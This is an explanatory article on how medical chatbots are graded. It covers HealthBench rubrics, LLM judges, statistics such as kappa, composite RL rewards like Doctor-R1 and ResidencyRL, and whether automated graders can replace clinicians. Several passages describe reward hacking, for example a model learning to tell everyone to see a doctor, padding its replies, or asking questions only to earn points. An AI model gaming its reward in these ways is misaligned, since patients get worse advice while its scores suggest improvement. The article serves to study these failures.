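# Composite reward scores and clinician judgment in evaluating medical chatbots

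## Two ways to grade a medical chatbot's answer

A medical chatbot uses a large language model to answer health questions in ordinary language. Developers can ask clinicians to grade its answers, which is slow and expensive, or have software score them. Automated scoring usually covers several qualities, such as accuracy, safety and the use of medical terms. Developers often combine these scores into a single number, the composite reward, and use it to compare or train chatbots. Clinicians can rank the same answers differently, especially on empathy, ethics and how a conversation unfolds.

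Suppose a parent types "My baby has a fever." The chatbot replies that fever is common and usually passes, suggests fluids and a dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or ibuprofen, and advises calling a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. A scoring program can use only the text. It might count the medical concepts that the reply shares with a reference answer, check that the reply mentions a doctor, and search for forbidden statements, and this reply would score well on all three.

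A clinician would want to know how old the baby is. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, puts any child under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more in its high-risk group. If the first contact is by phone, it asks for the child to be assessed face to face within two hours. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)* allows one exception, for babies who had their vaccines in the previous 48 hours. The NHS also tells parents not to give paracetamol to babies under two months or ibuprofen to babies under three months. The clinician would then ask about feeding, waking, rashes and recent travel. The chatbot's reply is reasonable for a contented ten-month-old but dangerous for a six-week-old. The best first reply may be "How old is your baby?", which contains almost nothing that a concept-counting score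 would credit.

The automated score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, which here is whether the reply helps this baby. To find out how good a proxy is, evaluators must compare it with a reference standard, which might be one clinician's verdict, a panel's verdict, a guideline such as NICE's, or what happened to the patient afterwards.

Automated scoring can be more refined than counting concepts. A grader can use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, such as "asks the baby's age", that the grader marks as met or not met for a given answer. The grader can be an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. Several judges form a jury when the developers pool their verdicts. Much recent work on medical chatbots pairs a rubric with an LLM judge, and a good deal of it uses the same test.

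### HealthBench

OpenAI released that test, HealthBench, in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria, and involved 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). Language models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to make models fail supplied others. Earlier tests were mostly multiple-choice exams, and The National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) noted that developers were already announcing scores of 90% or higher on them. HealthBench is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores, which the company revised in September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration in its runs.

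Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the chatbot writes a reply. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, then grades the reply against that conversation's rubric, one criterion at a time. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 criteria per rubric. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. A reply gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and it loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

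Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a UK government version of the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin and that she is scared of needles. The reply explains why doctors prescribe insulin and how to watch for low blood sugar. It also mentions that modern insulin pens have very fine needles, that her healthcare team can teach her to inject, and that pumps exist. The reply meets all four positive criteria, including one worth six points for addressing her needle phobia, and triggers neither of the two penalties, so it scores 22 out of 22. None of the criteria covers whether a frightened patient would feel that anyone had listened to her. By Inspect Evals' figures, 39% of the criteria across the whole test concern completeness and 33% accuracy, compared with 8% for the quality of communication.

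A rubric can also be severe. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's commercial assistant and published some of its failures. In one, a clinician describes a hemophilia patient who is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids but never told the user to call for emergency help. For that omission it missed out on 10 points and received a 10-point penalty, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25.

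The criteria come in two kinds, and the difference matters when interpreting a HealthBench result. Physicians wrote most of them for a single conversation, like the one about warfarin. Another 34 are consensus criteria, general behaviors that at least two physicians validated and that recur across 3,671 of the conversations. *RubricsTree* (2026) lists referring emergencies and responding appropriately under uncertainty among them. Chatbots do much better on the consensus criteria. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, on 3,474 HealthBench questions. On accuracy and completeness, the overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria and 43% of the case-specific ones. Of the overviews given the general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. For some of these questions, physicians had also named a particular false or harmful claim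 to avoid, and 28% of the passing overviews for those questions made such a claim. OpenAI's 2025 chart for GPT-5 shows the same pattern, with 95.7% on the consensus criteria, 67.2% on the full test and 46.2% on a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

The choice of judge also affects the score. With GPT-4.1 as judge, OpenAI reported a full score of 53.0 for its open model gpt-oss-120b. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 59.9 for the same model at the same reasoning setting with Google's Gemma-4-31B as judge, and 69.3 with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on case-specific criteria but stricter on consensus criteria, so a constant correction can't convert one judge's scores into another's.

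OpenAI published a set of physicians' gradings for checking judges such as GPT-4.1, and Agnoli and colleagues reran the check on a sample of 3,000. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.707 on macro-F1, a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681. That is a good result for GPT-4.1, but all 60,896 physician judgments in the set concern the 34 consensus criteria, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The set therefore cannot be used to measure how well GPT-4.1 grades the case-specific criteria, which make up nearly all of the 48,562 criteria and which chatbots fail more often.

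Physicians have also taken the test. In OpenAI's study, replies they wrote without AI scored 0.13, while physicians who could consult the models of April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries and adjusts scores for the length of the reply. On that test, physicians' replies scored 43.7 and OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. These figures may be evidence that the models now answer better than doctors do, but the rubrics may also favor exhaustive replies that busy doctors seldom write.

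### Ranking models and training them

Developers use the score both to rank finished models and to train models through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, receives a number called the reward for each one, and changes so that answers with high rewards become more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the HealthBench score directly as the reward. The model writes eight replies to each prompt, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and the training step favors replies that score above the average of the eight. The cycle repeats with new prompts.

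*EvoRubrics* (2026) shows a model's replies, before and after this kind of training, to a parent asking which medicine helps with a sick child's symptoms. Before training, the model replied with one sentence that suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen and advised checking the child's weight and asking a doctor if unsure. It scored −51. The trained model scored 49 with a much longer reply that listed signs of dehydration and reasons to go to an emergency department. Many clinicians would probably prefer the longer reply too because of those warnings, but they might also notice that it first declines to recommend specific medicines and later names the same two.

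A flaw in a score can do more harm when the score is used to train a chatbot than when it is used to rank chatbots. For example, a judge might award points whenever a reply contains the words "see a doctor", whether or not the advice fits. In a ranking, this slightly raises the scores of chatbots that happen to use the phrase. In training, a chatbot is rewarded for the phrase thousands of times and will probably learn to send everyone to the doctor. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

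Developers take some precautions. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps HealthBench's difficult subset for the final test and trains on the other conversations, so the model cannot pass by memorizing cases. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) uses a small judge for the reward and GPT-4.1 for the final evaluation. A doctor labeled 200 of the verdicts, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctor more closely than the small judge did. A second judge helps correct for the first judge's quirks, but not when both miss the same problem or the rubric doesn't cover it.

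### Measuring agreement

Studies that compare automated scores with clinicians' judgments report several statistics. Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa adjusts this agreement for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numerical scores and is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or noise. A rank correlation measures how similarly two graders rank the answers, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated orders to −1 for reversed orders. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a score places a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, and 0.5 is chance level.

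Raw agreement and kappa can give very different impressions of the same judge. Suppose a clinician and an LLM judge each label 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Clinician: unsafe | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The judge and the clinician agree on 88 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 88%. But both label most answers "safe", so they would often agree by chance. We would expect both to say "safe" by chance on 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of answers and "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%, for a total of 83.6%. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. The judge caught 3 of the 10 answers the clinician labeled unsafe. A judge that labeled every answer safe would catch none of them, but its raw agreement would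 be 90% and its kappa would be zero.

This problem arises in real audits. In *MeditronFO*, a clinician checked 60 items of synthetic medical text and flagged four for unsafe recommendations. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, acting as judge, found two of the four, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply agreement on 56 of the 60 items, so a report that gave only raw agreement could have listed 93% for a judge that missed half of the unsafe items. Chance accounts for less of the agreement when the verdicts are more evenly split. Agnoli and colleagues compared a program with human coders on whether 100 statements had support in their cited sources, and the humans found support for about two thirds. Raw agreement was lower, at 81%, but kappa was higher, at 0.61.

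Researchers disagree about how closely automated scores need to match clinicians' judgments, and whether clinicians are the right standard. Some hold that automated graders can already take over most of the grading, because they agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Others argue that a score can be a fair guide to finished models but stop being one as soon as developers train a model on it. They cite evidence from medical training runs such as those in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A third group argues that clinicians' verdicts vary so much that a gap between a clinician's verdict and an automated score does not show which is wrong.

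## How a composite reward is computed

What a composite reward can register depends on its ingredients, and developers choose very different ones. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, built a fairly simple reward out of three. They trained small language models to answer questions from US medical licensing exams in words instead of by picking a letter, and scored each answer with this formula:

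reward = 0.6 × judge term + 0.3 × concept overlap + 0.1 × repetition score

The three terms and the total each range from 0 to 1. An LLM judge assigns the judge term. Concept overlap compares the answer with a reference answer. The repetition score is high for normal prose and drops when an answer repeats the same sequences of words.

### Concept overlap

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a headache. The reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Take paracetamol for the headache."

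A program called a concept linker finds the medical terms in a text and looks them up in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large vocabulary that gives each medical concept its own code. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" share one code, while warfarin and heparin, another blood thinner, have separate codes. The program does this for both the answer and the reference, and then computes

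overlap = 2 × shared concepts / (concepts in the answer + concepts in the reference)

Suppose the linker finds five concepts in the reference: ibuprofen, warfarin, bleeding, paracetamol and headache. A chatbot replies, "Acetaminophen is a better choice than ibuprofen for your headache while you are on warfarin." All four concepts in the reply match the reference, since acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug. The overlap is 2 × 4 / (4 + 5), or 0.89.

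Swapping the two painkillers in the reference gives "Do not take paracetamol with warfarin, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Take ibuprofen for the headache." This advice could cause a serious bleed, but it contains the same five concepts as the reference, so its overlap is a perfect 1.0. A set of concepts contains no information about their order, how they relate, or whether a "not" comes before one of them. "Take warfarin" and "do not take warfarin" therefore get the same score against any reference. Tanna and Jindal acknowledge that an answer with all the right concepts in a nonsensical order would still score well, and they give this as the reason for keeping a judge in the reward.

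The formula also deliberately penalizes concepts that the reference lacks. If the score were only terminology coverage, the share of the reference's concepts that the answer mentions (4 out of 5 for the first reply), a model could raise it by listing medical terms indiscriminately. But the formula also penalizes useful additions. If the first reply also warned about stomach ulcers, black stools and alcohol, its overlap would fall from 0.89 to 2 × 4 / (7 + 5), or 0.67.

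Concept linkers also make mistakes. On a labeled clinical sample, the linker that Tanna and Jindal used had a precision of 0.78 (78% of the concepts it reported were correct) and a recall of 0.67 (it found 67% of the concepts present). If its errors in two texts were unrelated, a perfect paraphrase of the reference would score only about 0.78 × 0.67, or 0.52. The real score is probably higher, because the linker will tend to make the same mistake on the same word in both texts. An answer that copies the reference's wording still has an advantage over one that says the same thing differently.

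### Word overlap

Concept overlap improves on an older family of metrics that compare words. Researchers developed BLEU (2002) and METEOR (2005) for machine translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, and later applied all three to chatbots. BLEU measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of answers that are too short. ROUGE-1 uses the same formula as concept overlap but counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra words.

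These metrics do badly on the warfarin example. The dangerous reply uses exactly the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 1.0. ROUGE-2, which is partly sensitive to word order, still gives it 0.89 because the swap leaves 16 of the 18 word pairs unchanged. The safe reply shares only four words with the reference ("ibuprofen", "for", "headache" and "warfarin") and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.24. Concept overlap at least gives the safe reply a high score too.

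Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, compared these metrics with an LLM judge. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 5,000 synthetic conversations between patients and doctors. On 84 test exchanges, the trained model scored higher than the original on every word-overlap metric. BLEU rose from 0.003 to 0.022 and ROUGE-1 from 0.18 to 0.22, and all the differences were statistically significant. GPT-4 graded 20 of the replies from each model on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave the original slightly higher scores on all four qualities it rated, including accuracy (2.80 against 2.65) and helpfulness (3.25 against 3.15).

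Sun and colleagues call this a profound disagreement between the metrics and GPT-4, but none of the differences in GPT-4's evaluations came close to statistical significance, and 20 replies are too few to tell which model it would favor in general. The safer reading is that training made the replies sound more like the references without detectably improving GPT-4's evaluations of them. No clinician read the replies, so the study can't show whether the metrics or GPT-4 came closer to medical opinion.

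### The judge term

In Tanna and Jindal's reward, the judge is a frozen copy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that they also trained in their main experiment. It receives the question and the answer but not the reference, so it has to rely on its own medical knowledge. It rates clinical accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety. Instead of one rating, it assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 5. The judge term is then

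1 − H(p) / log₂ 6, where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

H(p) is the entropy of the rating probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. It is 0 when the judge puts all the probability on one rating, and log₂ 6 (about 2.58) when it gives all six ratings equal probability. The term is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

As printed, the formula for this term depends only on how certain the judge is about a rating, although Tanna and Jindal write that it rewards probabilities concentrated on high ratings. The term is 1 whether the judge is sure that an answer deserves a 5 or sure that it deserves a 0. If the judge considers a 4 and a 5 equally likely, the term is only 1 − 1/2.58, or 0.61.

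The two warfarin replies show how much this matters. Suppose the judge hesitates between 4 and 5 for the safe reply and is certain that the dangerous one deserves 0:

| | Safe reply | Painkillers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Concept overlap | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Repetition score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge term, as printed | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| **Reward, as printed** | **0.73** | **1.00** |
| Judge's average rating, divided by 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
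| **Reward with the average rating instead** | **0.91** | **0.40** |

As printed, the formula gives the dangerous reply the highest possible reward, even though the judge identified the danger. The code used in the experiments may well differ from the printed formula. In Tanna and Jindal's data, the judge term was higher for correct answers, but that would also happen if Phi-3-mini gave more confident ratings when an answer was right. The last row shows the obvious fix of using the average rating itself. This corrects the ranking, although the dangerous reply still receives 0.40 for its vocabulary and lack of repetition.

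The reward includes a repetition score because the models learned early in training to pad and repeat themselves, and the linker can't find concepts in incoherent text. Tanna and Jindal found that a small penalty made training more stable. The score can be computed without a judge or a reference, but it doesn't measure whether the medical content is correct.

### Choosing the weights

Tanna and Jindal set the weights of the judge and concept-overlap scores according to how well the composite predicted exact match, meaning agreement with the official exam answer, rather than by which quality matters more. They did this using 500 answers that the models had written before training. For Phi-3-mini, the rank correlation with exact match was 0.31 for the judge score, 0.38 for concept overlap and 0.44 for the composite. They fixed the weight of the repetition score at 0.1 without tuning it.

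The composite predicts correct exam answers better than either of its main components, though 0.44 is a moderate correlation. The official answer to an exam question is usually the name of a drug, a test or a disease, so weights that predict it well are not necessarily the ones a clinician would choose for a worried patient. This method also could not have given any weight to a quality such as kindness.

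A term's influence can also differ from its nominal weight. Like the HealthBench training described earlier, Tanna and Jindal's method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, here four answers, so only differences within the group count. If the judge term varies between 0.60 and 0.63 across the four answers while the overlap varies between 0 and 1, the judge can shift the reward by at most 0.02 and the overlap by 0.30. The overlap then accounts for nearly all of the difference in reward, despite having half the judge's weight. To know what a composite rewards in practice, a developer needs to check how much each term varies, which papers seldom report.

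### Did the composite help?

Tanna and Jindal tested the trained models on 500 new exam questions, comparing the composite reward with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate reference answers. For Phi-3-mini, exact match was 0.56 before any training, 0.68 after fine-tuning and 0.70 with the composite reward. The gain from 0.68 to 0.70 is not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Their main metric, word overlap with the reference, rose more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.202. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, training with the reward collapsed in every configuration they tried. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave that model an exact match of 0.775, the highest in the study.

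They also trained Phi-3-mini on parts of the reward, keeping the repetition score each time:

| Reward | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without concept overlap | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Concept overlap without judge | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| Both | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Tanna and Jindal attribute the 3-point difference between the first and last rows to concept overlap, though this difference isn't significant either (p = 0.18) and they advise against relying on it. They say that concept overlap catches substitutions that the judge misses, such as the antibiotic penicillin G for another, ceftriaxone. That is plausible, because the judge has no reference to compare with. When Phi-3-mini was trained with concept overlap but no judge, its exact match was barely above the untrained model's 0.56, but its word overlap about doubled, from 0.070 to 0.143.

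The exact-match figures also seem inconsistent with the paper's definition of an exact match, which is an answer that reproduces the reference word for word. Such an answer would have a word overlap of 1, so if 70% of answers were exact matches, the average word overlap would be at least 0.70, but it was 0.20. The scoring was probably looser than the definition, and may have accepted any answer that contained the reference phrase.

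No clinician rated any of the outputs. The study shows that a reward based partly on overlap with the reference produces answers that overlap more with the reference. This is useful for understanding the training method but gives little indication of whether a doctor would prefer the answers. Tanna and Jindal expect concept overlap to be harder to game than a judge, but they leave testing this to future work.

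### Rubric sums

When developers use a rubric, they usually combine the criteria with a normalized weighted sum:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight puts rubrics of different lengths on the same scale. The HealthBench score is a variant that leaves negative weights out of the denominator.

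A sum lets good content compensate for bad. For example, a HealthBench reply that earned 20 of 25 possible points but lost 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin would score 12/25, or 0.48, the same as a harmless but thin reply that earned 12 points. Few clinicians would consider these replies equally good. Some newer rewards are designed to prevent this.

### Doctor-R1

In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to interview simulated patients. A judge rated each turn of the conversation on eight qualities, from −5 to +5. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each had a weight of 1.0, information gathering had 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to expert standards had 0.7 each, and empathy and humility had 0.5 each. The turn's reward was the weighted sum of the ratings divided by the maximum possible sum, so it fell between −1 and 1.

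Before computing the sum, the program checks for serious failures. If the safety rating is negative, the reward is −1 whatever the other ratings are. If the safety rating is not negative but the reasoning or accuracy rating is, the reward is −0.75.

One published failure shows the effect of the safety rule. A patient has had bronchitis for a month, is losing weight and mentions taking over-the-counter medicines without naming them. The model asks about steam therapy and chest tightness, but not about the medicines. The judge rated the turn 4 for accuracy and 3 for reasoning, but −2 for safety because of the risk of a drug interaction. The weighted sum of all eight ratings is 10.1 out of a possible 31, which would have given a reward of about +0.33, but the safety rule set the reward to −1.

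Lai and colleagues also trained a version without these hard penalties. Of its responses, 1.8% received a negative safety rating, compared with 0.8% for the full version. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small. If the percentages refer to their 500 test cases, they amount to nine responses and four. The safety ratings also came from the same judge that supplied the training reward.

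A hard penalty also works only if the judge detects the failure. The judge here, Qwen3-8B, is a fairly small model. When two physicians scored 40 of the test cases, the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was low, and the paper reports it only as "above 0.24". The judge ranked GPT-5 first among four models, while the physicians ranked it third. The penalty is also abrupt, since a safety rating of 0 triggers nothing and a rating of −1 cancels everything else.

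At the end of the conversation, the model receives a separate reward for its diagnosis: 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

### ResidencyRL

The most elaborate of these rewards comes from Google. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash on complete simulated consultations. At the end of each one, the model also writes a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes. In one scenario, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She will say that she takes "a blood pressure pill", but she names it only if the model asks directly. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks earlier and which can cause this kind of swelling. A model that doesn't ask for the name may treat the swelling as an ordinary allergy.

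A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rates each consultation on 26 sub-axes from 1 to 5. The developers split the rating into eight calls to the judge, each with only the relevant documents, to keep one quality from influencing the rating of another. The program rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them within six groups. Management has a weight of 3/9, diagnosis 2/9, and communication, documentation, history-taking and conversational style 1/9 each. The program multiplies the weighted total by 3, so a perfect consultation earns 3 points.

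The calculation then subtracts 2 points if the model invents clinical information and 3 if it recommends something contraindicated, such as opioids for a patient who is hiding an addiction. In scenarios designed to provoke mistakes, the model also loses 3 points for missing a warning sign or underestimating the urgency. Smaller deductions apply to formatting errors and conversations longer than 30 turns. Liévin and colleagues added the length deduction because the model otherwise worked through every possible symptom instead of following up on likely causes.

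Doctor-R1 gives every unsafe turn the same −1, so its reward doesn't show which of two unsafe turns was worse. In ResidencyRL, by contrast, an otherwise flawless consultation with one contraindicated recommendation scores 0, and a poor one with the same mistake scores lower, so improving the rest of the consultation still raises the reward. But ResidencyRL caps the total penalty at 3 points. A single contraindicated recommendation already reaches that cap, so any further dangerous advice in the same consultation doesn't lower the reward further.

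Unlike Tanna and Jindal, the ResidencyRL team asked clinicians to compare the results. Board-certified physicians read consultations by the original and trained models in 97 cases, without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred the trained model's in 87.6%. This is good evidence that the composite rewarded roughly the right things. The team also reports that its automated graders systematically favor the trained model, a problem related to the effects of training on a score.

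### A plain sum

At the other extreme, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simply added up three scores for each simulated consultation:

- **Accuracy:** up to 5 points for the diagnosis and up to 5 for the recommended treatment, based on word overlap with the reference.
- **Information gathering:** 1 point for each question that the simulated patient answers, and −2 for each one that the patient refuses to answer.
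- **Protocol compliance:** −2 for a question in the wrong format and −5 for failing to reach a diagnosis within the allowed number of turns.

The formula has no explicit weights, but the points available for each component act as weights. A perfect diagnosis and treatment plan together earn 10 points. In a ten-turn consultation, a model could earn about 9 points just by asking nine questions that the patient answers, whether or not the questions are useful.

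Feng and colleagues chose word overlap for the accuracy score because a fixed rule leaves less room for reward hacking than a judge does. But word overlap can misjudge answers. If the reference diagnosis is "type 2 diabetes", the answer "type 1 diabetes" shares two of three words and earns 3.3 of the 5 points. If the reference is "myocardial infarction", the answer "heart attack" earns nothing. Concept overlap would score both answers correctly.

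The trained model nevertheless did reasonably well outside the simulation. In online consultations with 20 real patients, it gave exactly the right diagnosis for 14 (70%). The sample is small, but the result suggests that a crude reward can still teach a model to ask questions before answering.

### Where empathy and ethics fit

The four designs give little or no weight to the qualities on which clinicians and automated scores are most likely to differ. Tanna and Jindal's reward has no term for empathy, and neither does the plain sum. In Doctor-R1, empathy accounts for 0.5 of the total weight of 6.2, or 8%, so it can change the score by at most 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. In ResidencyRL, responding to emotions is one of three communication ratings. If the three count equally, it makes up about 4% of the score before penalties.

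Small weights can still have an effect. When Lai and colleagues set the weights for empathy and humility to zero, the model's empathy rating fell from 4.39 to 3.88 out of 5, though again their own judge did the rating. None of the four rewards has a separate rating for ethical conduct. ResidencyRL comes closest, since some of its training scenarios involve respecting a patient's beliefs.

The table lists the components of these rewards and what each can and can't detect. The entries for judges assume a competent judge, and every entry in the table describes what a component measures before anyone trains a model on it.

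| Component | Can register | Cannot register |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Wording shared with the reference | Synonyms; a dangerous swap that keeps the same words |
| Concept overlap | The right drug or disease under any of its names; a wrong one in its place | Negation, order, reasoning and tone; good advice that the reference lacks |
| Repetition score | Loops and padding | Whether the content is correct |
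| Judge's certainty (the printed formula) | How sure the judge is of its rating | Whether that rating is high or low |
| Judge's rating of a named quality | Reasoning, safety or tone, as far as the judge recognizes them | Errors beyond the judge's medical knowledge; qualities that nobody asked it to rate |
| Rubric criterion | A specific point that the rubric's author anticipated | Anything the author did not anticipate |
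| Hard penalty or safety flag | A serious failure, however good the rest of the answer is | Failures that the judge misses; further failures once the penalty reaches its limit |
| Points per answered question | Whether the patient answered | Whether the answer helped with the diagnosis |
| Protocol penalty | Wrong format, or no diagnosis in time | Whether breaking the protocol was right for this patient |

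## The view that automated graders can stand in for clinicians

The argument for replacing clinicians as graders starts from the fact that clinicians disagree. Two physicians who read the same reply often reach different verdicts on whether it meets a criterion, and evaluators usually accept either verdict. If an LLM judge agrees with each physician as often as the physicians agree with each other, replacing one physician with the judge would change no more verdicts than replacing that physician with a colleague. On this argument, a judge only has to match the human baseline, which is how often clinicians agree with one another, rather than be right every time.

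If an automated judge can stand in for clinicians, it has large practical advantages. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes a judge that graded AI-written clinical summaries in 22 seconds each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 against human evaluators. A developer can also run the same judge on next year's chatbot, when the original clinicians may no longer be available.

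The most important advantage may be that an automated grader can grade every answer. If a dangerous error occurs once in 500 replies, clinicians who grade 100 replies have an 82% chance of never seeing it. An automated grader that grades 10,000 replies would encounter about 20 such errors. Even if it flagged only half, the developer would have about ten to show to a clinician.

### Evidence of parity

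OpenAI compared the verdicts of GPT-4.1, the HealthBench judge, with those of 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with a criterion. Two physicians judged most cases. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, and that its agreement with physicians and the physicians' agreement with one another both ranged from 55% to 75%. These percentages are probably not raw agreement, because the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases.

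The macro-F1 is fairly good evidence for GPT-4.1 as a grader. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have 77% raw agreement with them but a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. The main limit, as described earlier, is that the check covers only the 34 consensus criteria.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, used a jury of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, to grade nine language models on a wide range of medical tasks. Each jury member rated an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the answer's score was the average of the nine ratings. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three qualities, with at least two clinicians per answer. The jury's intraclass correlation (ICC) with the clinicians' average was 0.47, and the average ICC between pairs of clinicians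 was 0.43. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), acknowledges that 0.47 may look modest but argues that clinical assessment is inherently subjective and that the jury did as well as the clinicians.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury agreed with clinicians more than they agreed with each other on 25 answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52), but less on 31 clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). The jury's overall figure also measures agreement with an average of two or more clinicians, which evens out some of their individual differences, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement between one clinician and another. If clinicians are equally reliable and their errors are independent, an ICC of 0.43 between pairs implies that a single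 clinician would reach about 0.50 against the average of two colleagues. The jury scored slightly below that, though 56 answers are too few to be sure of the difference.

BERTScore, a program that measures how similar an answer is to a reference text, reached 0.44, so it also matched the clinicians. But according to the journal version, metrics of this kind cannot assess medical accuracy. Passing this test therefore can't be enough to qualify a grader as a substitute for clinicians.

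Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, provide a more direct comparison. They collected the records of 539 patients at a public hospital in South Africa, and panels of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis for 300 of them. Ten language models also diagnosed the patients. Scoring every model on four qualities required more than 10,000 ratings, too many for the panels, so a jury of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did the scoring. For each of the 300 patients, the panel had also scored one randomly chosen model diagnosis from 1 to 5. A second human panel rescored 30 of these. The table shows how closely the jury and the second panel agreed with the original panels:

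| Quality scored | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panel | Kappa: jury | Kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury did better on every measure, but its lead was much smaller on kappa, probably because its scores averaged about one point lower than the panels'. A constant difference like this doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it lowers kappa. Bassett and colleagues later corrected the jury's scores to match the panels' level. The human baseline is also uncertain, since a correlation of 0.40 on 30 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.66.

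The jury and the second panel compared each model's diagnosis with the original panel's, without seeing the patients' records. The study is therefore good evidence that a jury can match clinicians at comparing a diagnosis with a known answer. It doesn't show that the jury could have graded the models' diagnoses without the specialists' diagnoses, or that it would match clinicians who could see the records.

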